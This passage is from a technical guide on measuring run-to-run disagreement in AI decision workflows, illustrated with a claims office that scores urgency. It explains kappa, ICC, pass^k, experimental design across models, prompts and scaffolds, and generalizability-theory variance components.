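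Kappa depends heavily on how common each decision is. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two runs, uses the average agreement between pairs of runs, which is 90.4% for the office's 100 claims. If half of the 500 runs end in approval, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.81. If 90% of them end in approval, chance agreement is 82% and kappa drops to 0.47, even though the splits and the flip rate are the same. An office that reports kappa should also report the approval rate and the raw agreement. Figalová and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, an alternative designed to be less sensitive to how common each decision is. For their two runs it was 0.84, almost the same as kappa, because keeping and rejecting were about equally common.

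The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can use the urgency scores themselves:

ICC = variance between cases ÷ (variance between cases + variance within cases)

Suppose the claims' average scores have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 15 points, and repeated runs of one claim have a standard deviation of 3. The ICC is 225 ÷ (225 + 9), or 0.96. Even with this high ICC, a claim that averages 61 will fall below the threshold of 60 in about 37% of its runs if its scores follow a normal bell curve. The ICC also depends on the mix of claims. If the office tested only claims of similar urgency, whose averages had a standard deviation of 3, the same workflow would have an ICC of 0.5.

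Mustahsan and colleagues applied the ICC to agents' successes and failures. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 questions. They also ran these and several other models 64 times on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. They advise trusting an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves.

Their own results are a good argument against that rule. For outcomes that are either right or wrong, the flip rate is twice the within-question variance, so readers can calculate it from the published figures.

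| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Flip rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | about 9% |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | about 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | about 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | about 18% |

On GAIA's hardest level, two runs of GPT-5 on the same question disagreed about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent, because its ICC was twice as high. GPT-4o's runs usually agreed because it got nearly everything wrong, but this also meant that its success rate varied very little between questions, which kept its ICC low. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was 14 points more accurate than GPT-4o, but by their rule we should distrust the gain because the ICC fell. The ICC is useful for judging how well a single run separates one case from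 another, but it's a poor guide to how often a claimant would get a different answer if the case were run again.

Estimating the ICC from few repeats can also be misleading. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest level was 0.43 with two runs per question and fell steadily to 0.30 with 64. The formula Mustahsan and colleagues used is a more likely cause than regression to the mean, which is their explanation. It treats the spread of the questions' average scores as the variance between questions. With only two runs, those averages are noisy, and the formula includes the noise in the variance, whereas the standard calculation subtracts it. Including the noise would by itself produce a fall of roughly this size.

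### Success on every attempt

None of these measures requires the office to know the right decision. When it does know, it can calculate pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a case succeed. If each attempt at a case succeeds with probability p, pass^k for that case is p^k, and the office averages this over cases. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

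Suppose senior officers review the 100 claims and disagree with the majority recommendation on ten, all of them claims on which the five runs were unanimous. A single run is then right 84.4% of the time. The workflow gets 70 claims right on all five runs, so pass^5 is 70%, and it gets 90 right at least once, so pass@5 is 90%. Raising the average of 0.844 to the fifth power underestimates pass^5 at 43%, because it assumes that every claim is equally difficult. To estimate pass^k for a smaller k, the office calculates the fraction of each claim's possible sets of k runs that are all correct. A claim with four correct runs out of five has six all-correct pairs out of ten, so its pass^2 is 0.6.

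The 30% of claims that fail pass^5 include ten that the workflow always gets wrong and twenty that it sometimes gets wrong. The first ten need a change to the rules or the model. Reporting unanimity alongside pass^k distinguishes the two groups, which pass^k alone can't do.

Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the experiment by Rabanser and colleagues, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model they tested. Google DeepMind has since built a benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, around this gap. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it was released on 24 November 2026. The exam uses deliberately easy questions on school arithmetic, reading comprehension, simple logic and similar subjects, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 92.4%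 of the question families right every time. When a single success was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. The best models can therefore answer nearly all of these questions, and they lose most of their marks through inconsistency.

Rojas doesn't give the number of attempts, and the 92.4% is hard to interpret without it. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of answering it correctly on all of ten attempts, but only a 37% chance on all of a hundred.

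### When totals hide the disagreement

A manager who watches only weekly totals could miss these disagreements. In the screening experiment, the two runs disagreed on 94 papers, 39 that only the first run kept and 55 that only the second kept. Most of these disagreements cancelled out in the totals, so the first run kept 493 papers and the second kept 509, a difference of 16.

The accuracy figures did not show the disagreement either. The first run had kept 261 of the 316 papers that the researchers later confirmed as relevant, and the second had kept 262. But the first run kept 14 relevant papers that the second missed, and the second kept 15 that the first missed, so whether these 29 were kept depended on which run the researchers used. Both runs missed another 40. The model was hosted, and Figalová and colleagues could not rule out an unannounced change to it overnight, which may explain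 some of the disagreement beyond random variation between runs.

People were no more consistent. An expert reviewer and a team of four trained students agreed on only 72.8% of the same papers (kappa 0.45). An office alarmed by its workflow's flip rate should measure its officers' consistency in the same way before deciding that the old system was more consistent.

Singh and Vempati found a similar pattern when they ran Llama 3.3 70B five times on 28 physics tasks. The average score, which gives partial credit, stayed between 0.770 and 0.796, while the number of tasks passed ranged from 13 to 16. At least three tasks must have changed between pass and fail, and more could have changed if some gains and losses cancelled out. In their main results, which used one response per task, the top three models passed 20, 19 and 19 tasks. Singh and Vempati sensibly call these models a leading group and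 don't rank them.

### How many claims, and how many repeats

Measuring a flip rate requires at least two runs per claim. Beyond that, the office can spend its budget on more repeats or more claims. An estimate can be off because the sample happened to contain unusually many or few unstable claims, or because the runs of a particular claim happened to agree or disagree more often than they usually would. Adding claims reduces both kinds of error, while adding repeats reduces only the second.

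Suppose that 80% of the office's claims get the same decision in every run and the other 20% get their usual decision in 60% of runs. The true flip rate is then 9.6%. With a budget of about 500 runs, the approximate 95% margins of error are as follows:

| Claims | Runs per claim | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | ± 3.7 points |
| 167 | 3 | ± 3.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | ± 4.1 points |
| 50 | 10 | ± 5.4 points |
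| 25 | 20 | ± 7.6 points |

Two, three or five runs per claim do about equally well, and after that each extra repeat costs more than it gains. Another mix of claims would change the figures somewhat, but the advantage of a broad sample usually remains. Mustahsan and colleagues derive a similar result for average accuracy, whose variance with n questions and T runs of each is

(variance between questions)/n + (variance within questions)/(nT)

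With a fixed total of nT runs, the second term stays the same, so only using more questions can reduce the standard error. In the paper's example, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each.

With two runs per claim, the office needs about 3.84 × f(1 − f)/m² claims to estimate the flip rate within a margin of error m, where f is the expected flip rate. If it expects a flip rate near 10%, it needs about 140 claims for a margin of 5 percentage points, 385 for 3 points and 865 for 2 points. Deciding whether a workflow is good enough to approve is a separate question and may require larger samples.

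Repeated runs of the same question should not be counted as independent cases, because that makes the margin of error too small. On GAIA's easiest level, GPT-4o answered 53 questions 64 times each, for 3,392 runs and an accuracy of 22.7%. Treating all the runs as independent, as one formula in the paper by Mustahsan and colleagues does, gives a margin of 1.4 points. They report a margin of 8.7 points, which accounts for there being only 53 different questions. The office should likewise calculate one flip rate per claim and base its margin of error on the spread of those rates.

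More repeats are useful when the office wants to know about particular claims. Five runs are a weak test of one claim, because a claim with a 90% chance of approval will be approved all five times more than half the time. Estimating the woman's chance of approval to within 10 percentage points could take nearly 100 runs. A practical compromise is to run every sampled claim two or three times and then rerun only those that got different decisions. The office should still calculate its overall flip rate from the first round, because the second round includes only claims whose runs disagreed.

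## Designing runs so that the sources can be told apart

Running the same claims repeatedly under constant conditions measures repeat noise. To find out how much the model, the prompt or a setting contributes to the disagreement, the office has to change them. It should plan those changes before the first run, because no later calculation can separate the effects of two things that always changed together.

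### Two changes and one difference

The usual mistake happens when a new model arrives. Suppose the office's supplier releases one and a member of staff rewrites the prompt to suit it. The office runs 100 test claims through the old set-up and then through the new one. The average urgency score rises from 58 to 67, and a report to management states that the new model scores claims nine points higher. The office has no evidence for that, because the prompt changed at the same time. Running the two missing combinations gives the full picture (all numbers are invented):

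| Average urgency score | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 58 | 60 |
| New model | 59 | 67 |

The new model alone adds one point, and the new prompt alone adds two. The other six points appear only when the office uses both, so they are an interaction effect and can't be attributed to either change alone.

Real interactions can be much larger. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran several models in each of four scaffolds. On 45 software repair tasks, with four runs of each, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in the Codex CLI scaffold, but MiniMax won by 63% to 32% in the OpenCode scaffold. Someone who had tested DeepSeek in Codex CLI and MiniMax in OpenCode would have seen 36% against 63% and probably concluded that MiniMax was far better.

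### Three ways to plan the runs

Suppose the office also wants to try a higher reasoning effort. Two models, two prompts and two effort levels make eight combinations. The table shows three plans, each of which runs 100 claims twice in every combination it uses. The costs are based on $0.20 a run, although high effort would cost more in practice.

| Model | Prompt | Effort | One change at a time | Half the combinations | Every combination |
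|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Normal | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| New | Old | Normal | 200 | – | 200 |
| Old | New | Normal | 200 | – | 200 |
| Old | Old | High | 200 | – | 200 |
| New | New | Normal | – | 200 | 200 |
| New | Old | High | – | 200 | 200 |
| Old | New | High | – | 200 | 200 |
| New | New | High | – | – | 200 |
| **Total runs** | | | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| **Cost** | | | $160 | $160 | $320 |

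**Changing one thing at a time** shows how each change affects the current set-up. That is enough if the office will adopt only one change, but it can't reveal interactions between changes. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested two models with a scaffold they had built so that they could switch off one mechanism at a time. Removing the planning tool cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks by 18 percentage points but made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's, so they might have dropped the tool as useless if they had tested only Qwen.

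**Running every combination** of model, prompt and effort, which statisticians call a crossed design, separates all the average effects and interactions. It also uses the runs efficiently, since every run contributes to the estimates for all three. But the number of runs grows quickly. In their main experiment, Wang and her colleagues ran every combination of five models and five scaffolds three times on each of 107 tasks, which took 8,025 runs.

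A partial design runs **half the combinations**. The half in the table is the current set-up and the three combinations that change two things. For each change, the office can compare 400 runs with 400, whereas changing one thing at a time compares 200 with 200. The drawback is that some interactions look like average effects. Suppose the new prompt adds eight points at high effort only, and nothing else affects the score. The combination with the new prompt and high effort, which uses the old model, then scores 66, and the other three score 58. The two combinations with the old model average 62 and the two with the new model average 58, so the new model seems to lower scores by four points even though it has no effect.

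Partial designs are most useful for a first look at many factors. Seven factors with two options each make 128 combinations, but a standard plan that runs only 16 of them keeps the seven average effects separate from every interaction between two factors. The office can then test every combination of the few factors that turn out to matter.

An unplanned partial set is much less useful. The public leaderboard data that Hardy and colleagues analysed include a programming-contest benchmark with 13 models and two scaffolds, but only 14 of the 26 possible pairs. Only one model can have run in both scaffolds, so any direct comparison of the scaffolds rests on that model. If no model had run in both, a difference between the scaffolds couldn't be told apart from a difference between the models run in them. Statistical assumptions could still produce an estimate, but they can't replace the missing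 evidence, as Hardy and colleagues point out.

### Choosing what to vary

The result of any of these designs depends on which options the office includes. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports an experiment with three models, three scaffolds and 100 coding tasks, run twice, and concludes that the scaffold can matter more than the model. But the researchers picked three models with similar leaderboard scores and three scaffolds chosen to be different. If they had included one strong and one weak model, the model might well have mattered more. An office should vary the models and prompts it might really use, rather than the most similar or most extreme ones.

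To test whether a prompt's wording matters, the office has to change the wording while keeping the request the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode. A version that tells the model to treat rent arrears as urgent changes the policy, so the office should test it as a policy change.

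Some factors combine several variables. Wang and colleagues ran each scaffold as its makers released it, so swapping one for another changed the prompts, tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules together. This comparison helps a buyer choose a product but doesn't show which change caused the difference, so they built a scaffold with parts that could be switched separately.

A switch is also informative only if the test runs use the feature it controls. In the released scaffolds, automatic summaries of earlier steps occurred in only 2 to 5% of runs, so they could explain very little. For the switch experiment, Wang and colleagues made summaries necessary by reducing the amount of text the model could receive at once. Without summaries, Qwen reached that limit in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its success rate fell by 39 points. The claims office would learn nothing about a rule for missing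 payslips from test claims that all include a payslip.

Holding a factor constant doesn't remove its influence. If the office tests only one model, and that model overrates the urgency of claims with long covering letters, the error will look like a real difference between the claims.

### Settings that exist for one model only

Some combinations of settings are impossible. Palacios and colleagues, for example, could not set Claude Opus 4.8 to a temperature of zero. Suppose the claims office's old model offers low, medium and high effort, and the new one offers only "extended thinking" on or off. The settings are then nested within the models, meaning each setting belongs to only one model. The office can measure how much effort matters for the old model and how much thinking matters for the new one, but it can't test whether effort affects the two models differently, because "high" on the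 old model has no counterpart on the new one. When the office compares the models, it should state which setting it chose for each.

Cases can be nested too. *EO-Agents* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model filters pairs of datasets, another generates research hypotheses from them and a third judges the hypotheses. The researchers assigned GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to each role in all eight combinations. Each pairing of filter and generator produced its own 40 hypotheses. Both judges can score all 160, so they can be compared on identical material. The generators can't be compared that way, because their scores come from different hypotheses.

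When only a few combinations are missing, the simplest solution is to analyze a smaller grid that has no gaps. Two of the six benchmarks Zhang and colleagues used require image processing, which DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview can't do. For results across all six, they dropped that model and kept the other three in all four scaffolds, for 35,472 runs. They reported DeepSeek's results on the other four benchmarks separately.

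### Why each combination needs at least two runs

Suppose the office tests the old and new prompts with one run each. The woman's claim scores 63 with the old prompt and 58 with the new one, while most other scores hardly change. This could be an interaction between prompt and case, meaning that the new prompt affects her claim in particular, or it could have nothing to do with the prompt, since her claim also scored 63 and 58 on two days when nobody had knowingly changed anything.

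Running each prompt twice helps separate the effect of the prompt from repeat noise. If the old prompt gives 63 and 62 and the new one gives 58 and 57, the prompt is the likely cause of the difference. If the old prompt gives 63 and 57 and the new one gives 58 and 64, the difference between the first runs was probably repeat noise. The first runs are 63 and 58 in both cases, so one run of each prompt would not distinguish them.

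Single runs are still useful for averages. Over 100 claims, much of the noise cancels out, so the office can tell whether the new prompt raises scores in general, but not which claims the prompt affects and therefore which claimants would be treated differently.

Many published comparisons have too few repeated runs to separate the interaction of task, model and scaffold from noise. Hardy and colleagues could not separate them because the leaderboards rarely repeat a combination. *Harness-Bench* (2026) crosses every model with every scaffold, but according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, it runs each combination of task, model and scaffold only once.

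The latter paper's comparison of three models in four scaffolds shows how much a repeat can change the interpretation of results. The researchers used 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with one run per task. The largest effect of changing only the scaffold was a drop in GPT-4o's success rate from 0.667 to 0.400, or four tasks. When they reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tool-calling scaffold with nothing changed, its success rate rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a change half as large as that scaffold effect and due to repeat noise alone.

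The two figures come from different models, and a single rerun gives a poor estimate of noise, so GPT-4o's own noise could be larger or smaller. Eight of its 15 tasks had different results under the two scaffolds, with six favouring tool-calling and two favouring the other scaffold. If the scaffold made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 29% of the time. The researchers would have needed nearly 60 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. They rightly present the numbers as estimates and claim no significant difference.

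Two runs per combination are a minimum, enough to estimate the noise across all the claims together but not for any one claim.

### Freezing the earlier stages

In a workflow with several stages, the office can isolate one stage by saving the earlier stages' output and rerunning only the rest. Ma, Feng and colleagues used this method in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and software tools. An AI judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reads the record of each run and decides whether the agent succeeded. To see how much the judge varied, they ran it three times on the same saved records. They also repeated the whole test three times with two of the agents.

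| Agent | Judge repeated on saved records | Whole test repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The figures are standard deviations of the success rate, in percentage points. All are small, and Ma and colleagues conclude that neither source of noise changes the ranking of the models they ran more than once.

We can't tell from the table how much of the noise comes from the judge. Repeating the whole test includes judging the new records, so the results should vary at least as much as when only the judging is repeated. For Kimi they varied less, probably because three runs are too few to measure a standard deviation. If success rates follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Counting how many individual verdicts changed would have been more informative than comparing success rates, and is easy to do from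 the saved records.

Saved records also allow a fair comparison of different judges. Ma and colleagues had three judges score the same records, and Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate was 48.8%, 53.5% or 58.5% depending on the judge, so the ten-point range comes entirely from the judging. The difference between judges also depended on the agent. A Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than a Gemini judge did, but scored other agents only 1.3 points higher.

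Another experiment by Ma and colleagues shows how freezing can go wrong. To test whether the model that wrote the test tasks affected the results, they gave GPT-5.4 the same 258 saved outlines that Gemini 3.1 Pro had expanded into tasks. GPT-5.4 failed to produce valid data for 80 of them, and an automatic quality check rejected another 78, which left 100. The Gemini tasks had also passed a solvability check and human review, while the GPT-5.4 tasks had not. The researchers acknowledge that the success rates on the two sets were not comparable, even though both sets began with the same outlines.

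In the claims workflow, the office could save the policy passages and income figure from one run and have the model score the claim several times. Any spread would come from the model step and its configuration. To measure the search as well, the office could run the search twice for each claim and have the model score each set of passages twice. For 100 claims, that means 200 searches and 400 scores. Two scores based on the same passages differ only because of the model step. If scores based on different passages differ by more, the search is adding variation.

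Freezing a stage's output works less well when a later stage can send the workflow back to that stage. For example, if the model can trigger another search when the passages lack the answer, using saved passages prevents that search. The office should therefore also repeat some complete runs.

### Order, cases and the threshold

If the office runs every claim with the old prompt on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, it changes both the prompt and the day. Anything the supplier did overnight will look like an effect of the prompt. The office can avoid this by interleaving the runs. It takes each claim through all the combinations within a short period, in random order, and spreads the claims over several days. Random order also prevents the same combination from always running first, which could affect the results because a server's cache can retain data from earlier requests.

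*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) includes a comparison between runs whose exact model versions could not be recovered. For one model, the older runs in one condition recorded the name "deepseek-chat", while the runs chosen for comparison recorded "deepseek-v4-flash". The researchers therefore report the difference in names and don't treat the comparison as an experiment on a single version.

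Every combination should also use the same claims. Suppose, as before, that claims differ with a standard deviation of 15 points and repeated runs of one claim with a standard deviation of 3. The office compares two prompts that affect all claims equally, using 100 runs of each. If each prompt gets different claims, the difference in averages has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If both get the same claims, the differences between claims cancel out and the standard error is about 0.4 points.

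Decisions change most often for claims scoring near the threshold of 60, so it makes sense to test a larger share of these claims and then weight the results to correct for it. Suppose 20% of an office's claims score between 50 and 70. The office tests 100 of these and 100 others, and finds flip rates of 30% and 2%. Pooling all 200 gives 16%, which is far too high for the office as a whole. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2%, or 7.6%. The office should sort the claims with a preliminary run and leave that run out of the flip rate. Otherwise, the noise it wants to measure would partly determine which claims fall in each group.

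### The officer as a source of disagreement

The workflow includes the officers who review referred claims, and their judgments vary too. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe an audit at an insurance company in which several employees independently assessed the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to set premiums about 10% apart. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, which is the gap between premiums of $9,500 and $16,700. For claims adjusters it was 43%. The company had not noticed this variation because normally only one person handles each case.

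They divide such noise into three kinds, which correspond closely to the sources of variation in the AI workflow:

- **Level noise** is a general difference between people. One officer scores every claim five points higher than her colleagues do.
- **Pattern noise** is a difference that depends on the case. Another officer is average overall but strict with self-employed claimants, which is an interaction between officer and case.
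- **Occasion noise** is a difference within one person. An officer scores a claim 66 in March and 57 in April.

Separating them requires several officers to assess the same claims, and each officer to assess some claims twice without knowing it. Without these blind duplicates, the office cannot tell occasion noise from pattern noise, just as it cannot tell repeat noise from interactions when a workflow runs only once. The office could give five officers the same 40 closed claims, then give them ten of those claims again some weeks later with names and dates changed. That makes 250 reviews, or about 62 hours at 15 minutes each. This costs far more than the AI runs, but nobody's payment depends on the result.

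Ma and colleagues did part of this when they checked their AI judge. Three experts independently labelled the same 100 records as successes or failures, using the same information as the judge but without seeing its verdicts. Pairs of experts agreed on about 89% of the records. Since each expert labelled each record only once, we can't tell how often they would have changed their own labels on a second try. Only one person checked the separate AI judge that rated the simulated users, so we can't distinguish that judge's errors from the person's habits.

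Noise in the AI's score may also affect the decisions of officers who see it. The office can test this with closed claims whose runs disagreed. For the woman's claim, it gives every officer the same file but shows a random half of them the real output from one run, a score of 63 with "approve", and the other half the real output from another, a score of 58 with "refer". If 80% of officers approve after seeing the 63 and 50% after seeing the 58, the difference between the two runs has changed the approval rate by 30 points. A third group that sees no score would show which of the two scores leads officers to decide differently than they would on their own.

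The office can't get this information from its ordinary records. Officers normally review only the claims that the workflow refers, so when the woman's claim scored 63, no officer looked at it.

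## Estimating how much each source contributes

When an office runs the same claims through several models, workflows and configurations, it gets a large table of scores. In generalizability theory, a generalizability study reduces that table to one variance estimate for each source of variation. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict how dependable another arrangement of runs would be. Much of the arithmetic comes from analysis of variance, a standard method for comparing group averages. But Brennan points out that generalizability theory involves no significance tests, because the aim is to estimate how much each source contributes.

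### A score as a sum

The theory treats every score as a sum of effects. Here is an invented breakdown of the two scores for the woman's claim, supposing that nothing but repeat noise changed between Monday and Tuesday:

| Part of the score | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all claims and conditions | 55 | 55 |
| Case | +7 | +7 |
| Model | +2 | +2 |
| Workflow | −3 | −3 |
| Configuration | 0 | 0 |
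| Case-by-model | −1 | −1 |
| Case-by-workflow | +1 | +1 |
| Case-by-configuration | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat noise | +2 | −3 |
| **Score** | **63** | **58** |

The case effect of +7 means that her claim would average 62 over all the conditions the office considers acceptable, so 62 is its universe score. The workflow effect of −3 means that this workflow scores claims three points lower than acceptable workflows do on average. The case-by-workflow effect is the difference between her claim's average in this workflow and the score expected from those two effects. Repeat noise is the difference between a single run's score and her claim's average in this workflow.

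The office can never see these parts for one run, but it can estimate how much each of them varies. Every effect is a departure from an average, so each one averages zero. If the claims and conditions are random samples, the effects are also uncorrelated, which means their variances add up. Writing V for variance:

V(score) = V(case) + V(model) + V(workflow) + V(configuration) + V(case × model) + V(case × workflow) + V(case × configuration) + V(noise)

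Each term on the right is a variance component. Nothing so far requires the scores to follow a bell curve.

### First calculation: three workflows, one model

Suppose the office puts 50 claims through three approved workflows, four times each, with the same model and run configuration throughout. The study and its numbers are invented. Analysis of variance condenses the 600 scores into four "mean squares":

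- **Cases:** average each claim's 12 scores, take the variance of the 50 averages and multiply by 12.
- **Workflows:** average each workflow's 200 scores, take the variance of the three averages and multiply by 200.
- **Case-by-workflow:** average the four scores in each of the 150 combinations of claim and workflow. Subtract the average that the claim and workflow effects alone would predict. Square these differences, add them up, multiply by 4 and divide by 98, which is (50 − 1) × (3 − 1).
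- **Within cells:** take the variance of the four repeats in each combination and average it over all 150.

A mean square mixes several components, in known proportions:

| Source | Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1482 | V(noise) + 4 V(case × workflow) + 12 V(case) |
| Workflows | 1890 | V(noise) + 4 V(case × workflow) + 200 V(workflow) |
| Case-by-workflow | 90 | V(noise) + 4 V(case × workflow) |
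| Within cells | 10 | V(noise) |

The office solves these from the bottom up:

- V(noise) = 10
- V(case × workflow) = (90 − 10) ÷ 4 = 20
- V(workflow) = (1890 − 90) ÷ 200 = 9
- V(case) = (1482 − 90) ÷ 12 = 116

The subtraction is needed because averages over a few runs still contain interaction and noise. The 50 claim averages have a variance of 1482 ÷ 12, or 123.5. Of this, 116 comes from the claims, 20 ÷ 3 from the interaction, which is averaged over only three workflows, and 10 ÷ 12 from noise.

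AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026), part of an open-source measurement library, uses the same formulas. It marks repeat noise as unidentifiable if each combination has only one run.

Manufacturers divide the variation in their measuring instruments in much the same way. In JMP, a statistics program, "repeatability" is the variation within one operator's measurements of one part, and "reproducibility" is the sum of the operator and operator-by-part variances. For the office, repeatability is 10 and reproducibility is 9 + 20, or 29. Switching between approved workflows therefore adds almost three times as much variance as rerunning one of them.

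Repeat noise alone is enough to explain what happened to the woman. A variance of 10 means a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If noise follows a bell curve, two runs of the same claim under identical conditions will differ by five points or more about a quarter of the time.

The estimate of 116 for cases includes the effects that the one model and one configuration have on particular claims. It is the sum V(case) + V(case × model) + V(case × configuration), and no analysis of these 600 runs can separate these three terms. Nor can it detect a general shift caused by the model or configuration, because such a shift moves every score equally and becomes part of the overall average.

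### Second calculation: everything varies

To split the 116, the office also has to vary the model and configuration. Suppose it does this in a larger crossed study and gets the invented estimates below. The last two columns show which components count as error.

| Source | Variance | Error if only ranking matters | Error if the score matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 100 | | |
| Model | 4 | | 4 |
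| Workflow | 9 | | 9 |
| Configuration | 1 | | 1 |
| Case-by-model | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Case-by-workflow | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Case-by-configuration | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Repeat noise | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **160** | **46** | **60** |

The 116 from the first calculation is the sum of 100, 12 and 4. Of the 60 points of variance that count as error for a score, workflows account for 29, models for 16, repeat noise for 10 and configurations for 5. Changing the workflow is therefore the largest source of disagreement in this office, and most of its effect varies from claim to claim.

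For a single run with a randomly chosen model, workflow and configuration, the two summary figures are:

- generalizability coefficient = 100 ÷ (100 + 46) = 0.685
- index of dependability = 100 ÷ (100 + 60) = 0.625

The coefficient means that if the office scored all its claims twice, choosing a new model, workflow and configuration for the second round, the two lists of scores would have a correlation of about 0.685.

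The index is harder to picture, and Brennan advises reporting the size of the error alongside any coefficient. Here the error variance is 60, so the standard deviation is 7.7 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a claim with a universe score of 62, like the woman's, would score below 60 in about 40% of runs.

Brennan also gives a formula for the index that takes the threshold into account. It adds the squared distance between the average score and the threshold to the top and bottom of the fraction. With an average of 55 and a threshold of 60, the index is (100 + 25) ÷ (100 + 25 + 60), or 0.68. If the average were 40, the index would be 0.89, although the scoring would be no more precise.

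These figures assume that there are no higher interactions, such as a prompt that raises scores only with one particular model. The comparisons of agents described earlier give reasons to doubt this. An interaction between model and workflow would lower the index but not the coefficient if it affected every claim equally, and would lower both if it also depended on the claim. If the office leaves such an interaction out of its analysis, its variance is added to other components and makes them look larger than they are.

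### Why 0.685 and 0.93 are both correct

Now suppose the office has approved one model, one workflow and one configuration, and promises only that a claim would get a similar score if the same set-up processed it again. The general shifts no longer matter, since they are the same in every run. The interactions between the case and the three fixed facets are also the same every time, so they become part of the score that the office is trying to estimate. The coefficient becomes:

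(100 + 12 + 20 + 4) ÷ (100 + 12 + 20 + 4 + 10) = 136 ÷ 146 = 0.93

The index is also 0.93, because no general shifts remain to separate the two. The office can fix fewer facets too:

| Fixed | Signal | Coefficient | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0.685 | 0.625 |
| Model | 112 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Model and configuration | 116 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Model, workflow and configuration | 136 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

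The coefficient's denominator is 146 in every row because fixing a facet only moves variance from error to signal, as in Brennan's writing test. It does not make any run more consistent.

Brennan describes how the two answers are related. The 0.93 measures how well one run represents the approved set-up's average for a claim. Those averages have a variance of 136, of which 100 (a share of 0.74) comes from differences that would persist across all acceptable set-ups. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.685. An office could therefore standardise everything and report a coefficient of 0.93 while still giving claimants scores that partly reflect the peculiarities of its chosen set-up.

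The same thing happens with human raters. An examiner who marks the same essays twice will often agree with herself more than with a colleague, because her own habits count as signal in the first comparison and as error in the second. Brennan warns that how the marks were collected also affects such comparisons. If two examiners mark everything on the same day, the day is a fixed condition in the correlation between their marks, whether or not anyone intended that.

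The 0.93 is the right figure for a claimant who asks whether resubmitting her form would give the same result, but not if she asks whether another workflow that the office considers equally good would have treated her the same way, because that question is about different conditions.

### The decision study

If the office lets model, workflow and configuration all vary and wants an index above 0.625, it could average several runs of each claim. Averaging divides each source's component by the number of different models, workflows, configurations or repeats in the average, and leaves any other component unchanged.

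Five repeats in one set-up reduce only the noise, from 10 to 2. This lowers the error from 60 to 52 and raises the index to 100 ÷ 152, or 0.658. Even unlimited repeats could not raise it above 100 ÷ 150, or 0.667.

Using one run from each of two workflows halves the workflow, case-by-workflow and noise components. The error is then 4 + 1 + 12 + 4 + (9 + 20 + 10) ÷ 2, or 40.5, and the index is 100 ÷ 140.5, or 0.712. These two runs raise the index more than five runs did because they reduce the largest source of error.

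| Plan for each claim | Runs | Error variance | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 60 | 0.625 |
| Five repeats in one set-up | 5 | 52 | 0.658 |
| One run from each of two models | 2 | 47 | 0.680 |
| One run from each of two workflows | 2 | 40.5 | 0.712 |
| Two runs with a different model, workflow and configuration | 2 | 30 | 0.769 |
| One run from each of five workflows | 5 | 28.8 | 0.776 |

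Brennan reports the same effect in a Californian science test, in which 100 pupils each did five practical tasks and three raters marked every task. Pupils differed greatly in which tasks they did well, while the raters largely agreed. The index was 0.70 with five tasks and three raters (15 marks per pupil), and would be 0.80 with ten tasks and one rater (ten marks per pupil).

These estimates can also depend on where people take the measurements. Brennan reanalysed a study of 40 people who had their blood pressure taken three times in each of three places. For systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading), a single reading had an index of 0.84 in the laboratory but 0.38 at home. People differed by similar amounts in both places, but the variance from the person-by-reading interaction and noise was ten times as large at home (229 against 23), and it took six home readings to reach an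 index of 0.79. An office that estimated its components from tidy test claims could underestimate the number of runs it needs for real ones.

The higher a coefficient already is, the more observations it also takes to raise it further. In a design with one facet, raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 takes 22% more observations, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 takes 111% more.

### Yes-or-no decisions

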